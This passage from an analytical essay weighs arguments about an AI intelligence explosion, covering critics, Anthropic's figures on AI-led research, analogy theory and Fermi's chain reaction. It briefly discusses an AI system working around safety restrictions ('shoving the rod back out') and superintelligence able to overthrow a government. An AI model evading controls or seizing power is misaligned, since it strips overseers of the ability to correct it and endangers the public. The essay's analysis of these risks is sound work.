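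Thorstad defends the second reading by pointing out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. He asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as their transistor counts would suggest. That is a fair challenge, but chess ratings are themselves logarithmic, so they can't show which scale is right. Chalmers admits that his argument has a similar weakness, since for any measure of intelligence on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails.

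The ratio is useful for organising a disagreement but poor for making predictions. There is no agreed unit of intelligence and no agreed weighting for the quality of effort. Recalcitrance is also defined as effort divided by improvement, so the equation is true whatever happens. It yields a prediction only when someone can estimate recalcitrance separately in advance.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

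Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His wider complaint is with the claim that intelligence could then keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude. He doubts this, and calls it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. The pond empties no matter who is fishing, so AI researchers would face the same problem. This is true, but it concerns what a fixed amount of effort produces, and in an intelligence explosion the effort grows. The total catch can keep rising if the number of anglers grows fast enough to make up for the increasing scarcity of fish. Thorstad grants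 that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. It becomes serious over many rounds of improvement, as small declines compound.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. But a lasting tenfold speed-up in AI research, the case Ord described, still counts as an intelligence explosion in the wide sense. If half of the work can't speed up, the limit is twofold, and hardly anyone would call that an explosion. Anyone making this objection therefore has to estimate how much of the work can't speed up.

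Physical limits are another possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Such limits exist, and Chalmers agrees that they do, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop close to the highest level of intelligence that physics allows.

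Together, Thorstad's points considerably weaken the claim he set out to attack, that growth will continue until machines surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice. They are much weaker objections to the possibility of an explosion that runs for a few years, makes AI research several times faster and then stalls.

### An objection from computational complexity

In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued for a stronger, impossibility result, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that even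 the best program needs an impractical amount of time to solve large cases of them. McDermott took an extendible method to be one that yields, step after step, programs that quickly solve ever larger cases of the hardest problems in NP, which no method can do indefinitely if P and NP differ.

McDermott's theorem rules out programs that Chalmers's argument doesn't need. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are much better than people at research, and people can't solve these problems perfectly either. A delivery firm, for example, has little use for the shortest possible route through all its stops if a program can quickly find one that is nearly as short.

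McDermott also objected more simply in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* that a series of increases approaches a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every machine in the chain has to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. He added that extendible methods matter only for getting from AI to AI+, where one small improvement is enough. Both answers are correct, but defining the series this way doesn't show that machines would achieve the fixed gain. That again depends on the proportionality thesis. Complexity does bear on that thesis, as in Yudkowsky's argument for a fizzle, where each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work.

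The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord offered another impossibility argument, that ordinary computers can never lead to AI++ because they can never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that greater intelligence doesn't require a higher class. If people are equivalent to ordinary computers, then a mouse and Einstein already belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is its most intelligent possible member.

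### Sixty years without evidence?

Another criticism is that the thesis has never had empirical support. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that there have been "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon in the sixty years since Good described it. According to El Louadi, self-improvement experiments produce small gains over one or two cycles and then level off, and human researchers made every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025. Progress has also become more expensive. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over about five years, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

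The past sixty years hardly test Good's argument, which was about what would follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. No such machine existed in that time. The period does refute his 1965 prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The MMLU figures are also weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a measure without this ceiling, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, which has been falling about threefold a year.

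El Louadi's point about who does the research was stronger, but it quickly became dated. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, and gave the company's own figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, compared with under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and operated with full autonomy in none of it.

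The figures come from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its internal records for July and sorted into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so Anthropic's product was assessing its own contribution. A different kind of test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, gives the figures some support. It tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

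Companies therefore now do recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and the claim that it has never been seen is out of date. El Louadi is still right that no AI system improves itself without people. Anthropic's own expectations are fairly modest. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic described three futures in 2026 and judged the most likely to be one in which software engineering keeps accelerating while people remain in control of research on models. None of these figures tests the proportionality thesis, because the share of the work that Claude leads could reach 100% without anyone learning how much better the next model becomes as a result.

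### What can be settled without data

Chalmers and his critics made progress in 2012 with almost no measurements. McDermott and Bringsjord looked for a contradiction in the idea of an intelligence explosion and didn't find one, which is some reason to think an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. The argument also identifies three things an explosion would need: a capacity that amplifies itself, a link from that capacity to abilities that matter, and people or machines with the means and the will to use it. Measurements may show that one of these is missing, but an explosion would still need it.

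Conceptual reasoning can also expose a bad argument before there is any evidence. Chalmers recounts a parody he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone will believe the conclusion. If Good's argument is any better, it must be because of some fact about machines. Chalmers suggests that the pupil's brain limits what even a marvellous teacher can do, while the design of AI may have no such limit, or a much more distant one.

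Critics may not address an argument's premises even when they are set out explicitly. Only three of the seven commentators whom Chalmers counted as wholehearted sceptics engaged with his argument in detail. None of the 26 articles concentrated on the proportionality thesis, to the mild disappointment of Chalmers, who thought his case might largely depend on it.

### A century in a decade

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described two ways to think about a world with very capable AI. One is to work forward through the changes of the following decade. The other is to imagine a future that has gone well and work backwards to the ways people could fail to reach it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, his March 2025 paper with Moorhouse, begins with an exercise that works forward.

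The paper asks readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. Astronauts walk on the Moon in the middle of 1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. People would not think or negotiate any faster, so the paper offers a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The exercise shows why speed alone would be a problem, but it isn't evidence that progress will become that fast.

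MacAskill and Moorhouse use a lower bound instead of a precise curve. They first allow for diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. On that basis, they estimate that making a century's progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in total research effort over the ten years. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, so effort would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year.

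They compare this with a deliberately cautious scenario in which AI has just matched total human research effort, training runs can get no bigger, and no software feedback loop appears. Other improvements continue, but more slowly than in 2025. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. This is a thousand times the growth their argument requires, so they don't have to know whether the real growth is exponential or heads toward a singularity, as long as it stays well above the minimum. They conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

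The wide margin in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument allows for many errors, but it may not cover a bottleneck in experiments. If some experiments are indispensable and can't go faster, even a thousand times more thinking adds nothing once the laboratories are full. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and that AI could plan better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They also count average progress across all fields, so their conclusion could hold even if medicine made no progress. That is a legitimate way to define a century of progress, but an odd one, because we would expect a century to bring new medicines. The size of the margin also depends on their allowance for experiments, which is itself a guess.

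They also leave open whether AI progress would sustain itself. They write that a first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the second, while the second manages a gain of only 50% for the third. Progress would then slow from the start. Chalmers stipulates that every machine exceeds its maker by 10%, and Bostrom names the difficulty of doing so, but neither establishes how much better the next AI system becomes when the researchers who build it are 10% more capable.

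## Analogy: when a likeness supports a conclusion

Chalmers's argument depends on how much each machine improves on the last, a number that no definition can supply. To learn how such a loop behaves, people often reason to AI from a loop that has already run, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In an argument by analogy like this, the known case (the source) shares certain features with the unknown one (the target) and has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, contrasts analogies with metaphors, which convey likenesses in an open-ended way. An analogy lists the likenesses, so a critic can object to particular ones.

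### Counting likenesses

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count shared properties. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they share any other is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), also by Bartha, objects that nobody has a fixed way to count properties, and that the arguer chooses which ones to mention.

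Some likenesses also support no conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. For instance, both relations hold between a thing and itself, and if either holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

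Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better method in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She listed the properties of the source and the target in two columns. Someone wondering whether people live on the moon would write "spherical" in both columns, "atmosphere" under Earth and "no atmosphere" under the moon, and then "humans" under Earth and a question mark under the moon. The known likenesses make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unknown for the target, and the conclusion always comes from this group.

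Earth and the Moon are both spheres, but the Moon lacks air. When judging whether people live on the Moon, the difference matters more than the likeness, because people need air and have no particular need of a sphere. Hesse therefore considered how the features of each object relate to one another, as well as how the two objects compare. She required some observable likenesses and a causal connection between the features of the source. She also required that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

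These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he asked whether it would also attract lightning. Franklin knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction, but they occurred together so regularly that the argument was still good. He ended it by calling for an experiment.

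### Matching structure

A battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape, colour and substance, but both store energy and release it to power something else. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) based a theory on examples like this, arguing that people carry over the relations between things and drop the properties of the things themselves. Anyone who hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system will infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

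People don't carry over every relation when they draw an analogy. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass matters when the solar system is compared to an atom. Mass is part of a system with distance, attraction and orbit, where a change to one affects the others, and temperature is not part of that system. Gentner calls the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

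The principle describes well what people look for in an analogy, but a closer match doesn't always make a stronger argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the lakes better support the idea of life on the earlier, warmer Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this case that reasoning by analogy requires knowing how each factor bears on the conclusion.

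Structure also has little influence on which comparisons come to mind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which people had to invent a persuasive analogy for a new situation that had the same underlying relations as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film; when it did not, 30% did. Experts do better within their own field, but nobody has experience of an intelligence explosion. The comparisons that people think of first, such as bombs and film robots, may therefore owe more to surface resemblance than to structure.

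### A short test

Bartha's own proposal sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the features it shares with the target and the feature that the argument projects onto the target. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

For example, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would relieve pain too, and it did. The curved tails were evidence of pain relief because morphine was known to have both effects, even though a curved tail has no obvious connection to pain.

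Hesse's columns, Gentner's relations and Bartha's two conditions can be combined into four questions:

1. What does the argument conclude about the target, and how firmly?
2. In the source, what connects the shared features to that conclusion?
3. Does the target have the features on which this connection depends?
4. Does any known difference break the connection?

The swan example fails on the second question, and the example of people on the moon fails on the fourth. If nobody can answer the third, the analogy provides a hypothesis to investigate. That may be all its author wanted, because people often use analogies only to show that an idea deserves serious consideration. Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", then asked whether natural selection explained a large number of facts.

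Nobody can apply these questions mechanically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. The philosopher John Norton argues that no such rule exists, because each good analogy depends on particular facts about its subject.

### The Chicago pile

Early in his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates the question of returns on reinvested intelligence with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started it on December 2, 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago.

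When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases further neutrons. These may split more atoms, escape from the pile or hit something that absorbs them. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. With k at 0.9, a generation of 1,000 neutrons leads to one of 900 and then one of 810. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Adding bricks to the pile raises k, because a neutron then has more chances to hit uranium before it escapes. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lower k.

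Even below the threshold, the number of neutrons depends on k. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and each starts a chain that eventually dies out. The average chain adds up to 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. So each time Fermi had the last rod pulled out another six inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off at a higher value. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered it out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* describes the recording pen drawing a straight line until Fermi called for a control rod at 3:53. Fourteen doublings are an increase of about 16,000 times, but the Nuclear Museum puts the pile's output that day at only half a watt.

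### Why the pile was slow

For this pile k was 1.0006, so a doubling takes about 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006). If the doubling takes two minutes, an average generation lasts about a tenth of a second.

That is very slow for a nuclear process. Over 99% of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come out within about a ten-trillionth of a second of the split. The rest are "delayed", because they come from fragments of the split atom that break down later. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an average delay of 12.5 seconds for uranium-235, and its chapter *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* puts the delayed share at 0.65%. Together these figures add about 0.08 seconds to the average generation, or 94 seconds over 1,155 generations. This rough estimate is somewhat short of two minutes, but it shows that the delayed neutrons, fewer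 than one in a hundred, accounted for nearly all the time.

Yudkowsky rounds the delayed share to 0.6%, which gives the prompt neutrons alone a k of 1.0006 × 0.994 = 0.9946. Without the delayed neutrons the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived.

He compares this with a pile in which the prompt neutrons alone have a k of 1.0006. A doubling still takes about 1,155 generations, but each generation lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the neutrons double every tenth of a second. The 14 doublings that took Fermi's pile 28 minutes would take 1.4 seconds. Another 31 would, in theory, raise the output from half a watt to a billion watts, as much as a large power station, in about three more seconds. Both piles have the same k in their growth equations, but the first is controllable, while the second would be a disaster because its generations are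 much shorter.

A pile only slightly different from Fermi's could have produced the disaster. The prompt neutrons alone reach 1.0006 when the total k is about 1.0066, only 0.6% higher than it was that afternoon. At a total of 1.0012, the neutron count would still have taken many seconds to double. Someone who kept adding bricks and watched only the neutron count would have seen growth that got faster each time but stayed manageable, until k rose a little above 1.006 and the growth became too fast for anyone to stop by hand. They could not have located that point from the earlier readings alone, because it depends on the share of delayed neutrons, which the physicists knew about from studying uranium.

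In Yudkowsky's account, Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, gives measurement a larger role. The physicists' values of k from earlier experiments proved too low, and the pile reached critical size when it was only partly complete. They avoided an accident because they had taken readings throughout construction for this purpose and used them to predict the critical size. The summary of Fermi's own account, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), also lists these measurements. Fermi knew what to measure because he understood neutrons, but he still needed the measurements to get the right number.

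### What carries over to AI

Hesse's columns make it easier to see which parts of the example apply to AI.

| Atomic pile | AI development | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation of neutrons produces the next | AI systems help build their successors | Positive |
| Growth sustains itself only above a threshold | The same holds for any loop of this kind | Positive |
| A slow part of the loop limits the speed | Long training runs and chip factories may do so | Neutral |
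| k stays the same while the neutrons multiply | Each round changes the system and the problems that remain | Negative |
| Physicists could measure k and predict it | Nobody has an agreed measure of the return | Negative |
| Uranium does not work around a control rod | People and AI systems can work around obstacles | Negative |

People could use the nuclear pile to support several conclusions about AI, but not all of them pass the test. The claim that there is a threshold passes easily, but the pile adds little support for it, because a loop that returns less than went into it dies out, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle, and this would be true even without nuclear fission. We also can't tell from the pile where the threshold lies for AI, or whether any real system will cross it.

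The claim that the process cannot stop once it has started fails on the fourth question. Fermi could promise that the neutron count would keep climbing because a 16,000-fold increase did not noticeably change the pile. In AI research, ideas may become harder to find, as Thorstad argues, so the return could start above 1 and fall below it a few rounds later.

The pile gives better support to the warning that a smooth record does not guarantee a smooth future. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that it does, and a pile with k just under 1.006 is one. This doesn't make a sudden acceleration in AI likely, but it does mean that anyone who extends a curve should be able to explain what has been producing it. For AI, part of that explanation is the generation time, which here means the time it takes to build the next system.

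Fermi's pile is weak support for the optimistic conclusion that careful people can approach a dangerous threshold in AI safely, as he did with the pile, because the two cases differ in serious ways. Yudkowsky notes that nobody understands the range of possible cognitive algorithms as well as Fermi understood neutrons, and he expects no prediction as exact as the one about the last twelve inches of rod. He hopes only to learn whether AI systems that try to improve themselves could pass the threshold at all. AI developers also lack an instrument like the neutron counter, which showed the physicists how close they were to the threshold.

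The other serious difference is that uranium has no aims. Yudkowsky writes that the bricks in the pile "will not try to shove the rod back out". A rational agent, however, ordinarily looks for a way past an obstacle. This difference affects growth as well as control. An AI system or company that can get around a safety restriction may also be able to get around a shortage of computing power, so a limit that would stop a chain reaction might only slow an AI project.

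### An illustration that also persuades

In a footnote to the example, Yudkowsky writes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and adds, "No argument by analogy is intended". He only wants to start with a simple process before moving to a more complicated one. Later in the paper, he urges researchers to study the underlying mechanisms of growth instead of pursuing analogies with supposedly similar historical events.

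Hesse's paper *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* suggests a way to check such a disclaimer. A model that only aids the imagination may raise no deep logical problem, but anyone who uses it to make rational predictions about a new subject is relying on an argument from analogy.

Much of Yudkowsky's use of the pile is harmless by this standard, such as using k as a symbol for the return on reinvested intelligence. But he also remarks that if Fermi had simply piled on bricks to see what would happen, it "would not have been a good year to be a student" at Chicago. He then contrasts Fermi's understanding of neutrons with the lack of any such understanding of cognitive algorithms. Most readers will infer that building AI without that understanding is dangerous in the same way. This is an argument by analogy, despite the footnote. It is a reasonable argument for studying the mechanism, but it is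 not evidence that AI has a hidden threshold like the one at 1.006.

The choice of example matters too. A savings account also returns slightly more than went into it and grows exponentially, so it would have illustrated k well without suggesting that anyone might die.

### Barnett's objection

In January 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published an essay criticizing most analogies for AI risk. Among his examples from well-known figures, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that advanced AI was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever, and Hinton compared it to nuclear weapons. Cotra relayed a comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett complained that people mistake such comparisons for arguments, and often intend them as arguments, without a credible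 model of AI to support them.

He asked why the animal was a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that a bad outcome is possible, but he saw no reason to prefer it as a guide to what is likely. The analogy has trouble with the second and third questions of the test. A chimpanzee is dangerous because of strength and instincts that a kind upbringing doesn't remove, and a retriever is safe largely because people have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years. Finding out whether an AI system resembles either animal would require studying how training shapes the system, and neither animal helps with that.

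Barnett also said that people who worry about AI readily point out what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps, but are less critical of comparing it to aliens. He wanted everyone to use analogies much less and to argue from evidence and detailed models.

### The replies

One reader replied that Barnett had immediately used an analogy himself. His essay described future AIs as born into human society, shaped by people and filling roles that people had left open for them. This makes AIs sound like children, which makes steady, friendly progress seem natural. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not an argument, and he added a paragraph to the essay to make that clear. His answer didn't address the reader's other point, that assumptions are easier to spot in an open analogy than in what looks like a plain description.

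Another reply treated analogies as weak evidence that models and well-chosen reference classes should override. It allowed people to answer one analogy with another, provided they soon discussed whether the cases are alike in the relevant ways. This seems about right. Weak evidence is useful when there is little else, as Franklin's case shows, as long as people then investigate further.

Others defended analogies as a means of explanation. A physics textbook may compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, and it would be silly to object that the two are very different. One commenter therefore wanted critics to judge an analogy by the particular point it makes, not by overall resemblance, as Gentner's comparison of a battery to a reservoir also suggests. But a physics teacher already knows how fields behave and picks the string to match. Nobody has that knowledge of AI systems far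 more capable than today's, so a comparison meant to explain them can easily become a prediction about them.

The most useful suggestion was to treat an analogy as the start of an inquiry. On this approach, a likeness in some respects shows only that two things may be alike in others, and the next step is to find out whether they are. This can take a long time and end in failure. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms produced light much as tuning forks produce sound, and spent years searching the spectrum for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory eventually gave a different explanation.

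When the inquiry succeeds, it often makes the analogy unnecessary. An essay that collects analogies about AI safety gives an example. Someone argues that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because both may do more harm than good. An opponent objects that cigarettes are addictive and AI is not. The first speaker replies that addiction was only one example of a risk to which people cannot meaningfully consent, and that AI creates other such risks. The first speaker now has a direct argument with two premises, that governments may regulate risks to which people cannot consent and that AI poses some. Readers can accept or dispute either premise without considering cigarettes.

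The atomic pile also leads to a direct argument. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales, for example by rewriting its software, without first needing new chip factories. If the quick steps return enough to sustain the loop by themselves, progress can run at their pace. Otherwise, it has to wait for the slow steps. The argument now rests on an open question about AI research rather than on the likeness to uranium. The question is how much developers can improve AI through better software alone while the supply of chips stays the same.

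## Two disputed analogies: human evolution and AI in mathematics

Nobody knows how far better software alone can improve AI, so people look for cases in which intelligence or skill has already risen quickly. Two such cases have influenced many people. The first is the evolution of human intelligence from that of an ape, which Yudkowsky uses to argue that an intelligence explosion could be fast. The second is AI's sudden success in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will have similarly sudden success in AI research.

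### Hominid brains and diminishing returns

If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, natural selection should have needed far longer for each new gain than for the one before. Yudkowsky finds no sign of this among the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives). In his example, *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which then took about 1.8 million years to evolve into modern humans.

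He anticipates the objection that the three named fossils don't represent equal amounts of progress. He replies that brain sizes, preserved tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to have advanced linearly or slightly faster. He admits to some hand-waving here, and there is no common scale for comparing these kinds of evidence.

His argument about energy is more careful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use to the animal, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominid brains grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Improvements in how the brain works must therefore have made additional brain tissue more useful. Economists describe the same effect in lighting, where people may spend more on light when lamps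 become more efficient, because each unit of electricity produces more of it.

Hominid brains grew only fourfold, not a hundredfold, which also counts against sceptics who hold that equal steps in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky says he knows relatively little about what a brain larger than ours could achieve. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than modern people, which suggests that selection for size has not been strong recently.

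He also argues that if the returns had fallen steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has poisons so good that it has driven out the rest, whereas only one species builds cities.

But time is a poor measure of how much selection took place. As hominids did more with their brains, cleverness probably mattered more in the competition between them. Far more selection may have gone into the last 1.8 million years than into the period before, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies with two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearers' fitness by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000,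 the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance drops to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

This limits how far the returns in offspring can have fallen, but AI developers care about returns in problem-solving. Yudkowsky himself describes how the two could differ. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny gain in cleverness brings many more offspring. A slight improvement in an AI's ability to predict how proteins fold has no similarly outsized benefit.

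### From natural selection to engineering

Yudkowsky's argument from fossils to AI depends on comparing natural selection with engineering. He argues that engineers can generally do whatever selection can do more easily, because they can plan. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are hard to come by, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. He would therefore be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level, since selection took the second step so quickly.

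Yudkowsky then turns from natural selection, which improved hominid brains from outside, to an AI that improves itself and gets better at doing so as it becomes more capable. He concludes that such a system will either get stuck early or undergo a fast intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

Even if all this is granted, the fossil record supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws from it. Steady gains from steady effort correspond to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's ratio, and if effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. It could double every week or every twenty years. The doubling time depends on how much a year of engineering achieves compared with a thousand generations of selection, which we can't learn from fossils. Yudkowsky also has reasons to expect fast growth that don't come from hominid evolution, such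 as the slowness of neurons compared with computer chips.

### Selection for something else

The best-known objection is Paul Christiano's, to Yudkowsky's more dramatic use of the same history. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no remarkable result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and people, who developed language, mathematics and nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky infers that AI, too, might improve unremarkably for years and then jump. Hominids have existed for seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution, about the same proportion as one year in the history of AI since 1955, though the essay calls this comparison "forced".

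Christiano replies that chimpanzee evolution was not selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things may have been available for a long time without helping any ape survive. Once they did help, selection picked them up quickly. The essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap when it opens one, but only because it had neglected them before. AI companies want useful skills from the start, so Christiano expects them to take each easy gain as it appears and to make fairly smooth progress.

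Yudkowsky answers that natural selection didn't prepare people for nuclear engineering either. It shaped their brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He accepts that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim directly at generality, but he doesn't accept that it must therefore be smooth.

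Christiano has the stronger argument here. One part of the test for analogies is whether the target has the features the connection depends on, and the pressure that shaped human evolution was aimed at something else. His point also weakens the argument about diminishing returns, which the essay doesn't mention. If hominids were using up easy improvements that had accumulated over a long time, their steady progress shows only what happens while such improvements last. But he hasn't shown that AI progress will be smooth, because a company can take only the easy gains it knows how to look for.

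One can also doubt the analogy and still be alarmed about the speed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down.

### Culture and luck

A single human brain, however good, would not have discovered and harnessed electricity. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people share knowledge by talking and writing. The more we attribute the Moon landing to this shared knowledge, the less we can attribute it to better brains. And if a species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once, further improvements in brains or AI can't bring the same gain again.

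Yudkowsky sets out this objection fairly and follows it through several rounds. Chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, so the brain matters too. People may also have only just crossed the threshold. They share knowledge slowly and badly, while AI systems could copy complete skills and make thousands of duplicates of their best researcher. However, the step from no sharing to a little may be worth more than all the later steps together, but the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did. He doesn't claim to settle the matter. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they already have much of the benefit of our culture, and a new jump of this kind would have to come from what AI systems learn from one another.

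Shulman and Bostrom raised observer selection against the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but it is a less serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which rests on the few million years between *Australopithecus* and humans. He gives the example of many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed by luck will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so the openings are spread across the five hours. Similarly, if intelligent life requires several wildly improbable steps, observers should find them spread across their planet's history of billions of years. Such a step could have occurred much earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards, but a few million years is too short a period to be likely to contain one.

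### The same facts on both sides

Because so much depends on interpretation, people cite the same facts for a sudden rise in AI capability and for a gradual one.

| Fact | Reading that favours a sudden rise | Reading that favours a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| People and chimpanzees separated only about 7 million years ago | A small last step brought a huge gain in ability | Selection for these abilities began late, and they rose smoothly once it did |
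| People accumulate culture | Individual ability built up until social learning released it, and AI may have a similar backlog | The gain came from sharing knowledge and happens only once |
| Animals with more neurons can generally do more | Developers can add computing power far faster than brains grew | Each step, as from lizards to rats, takes about ten times as many neurons |
| Natural selection is blind | Engineers with foresight should find a design much sooner | Observers exist only where the search succeeded, so it may have been lucky |

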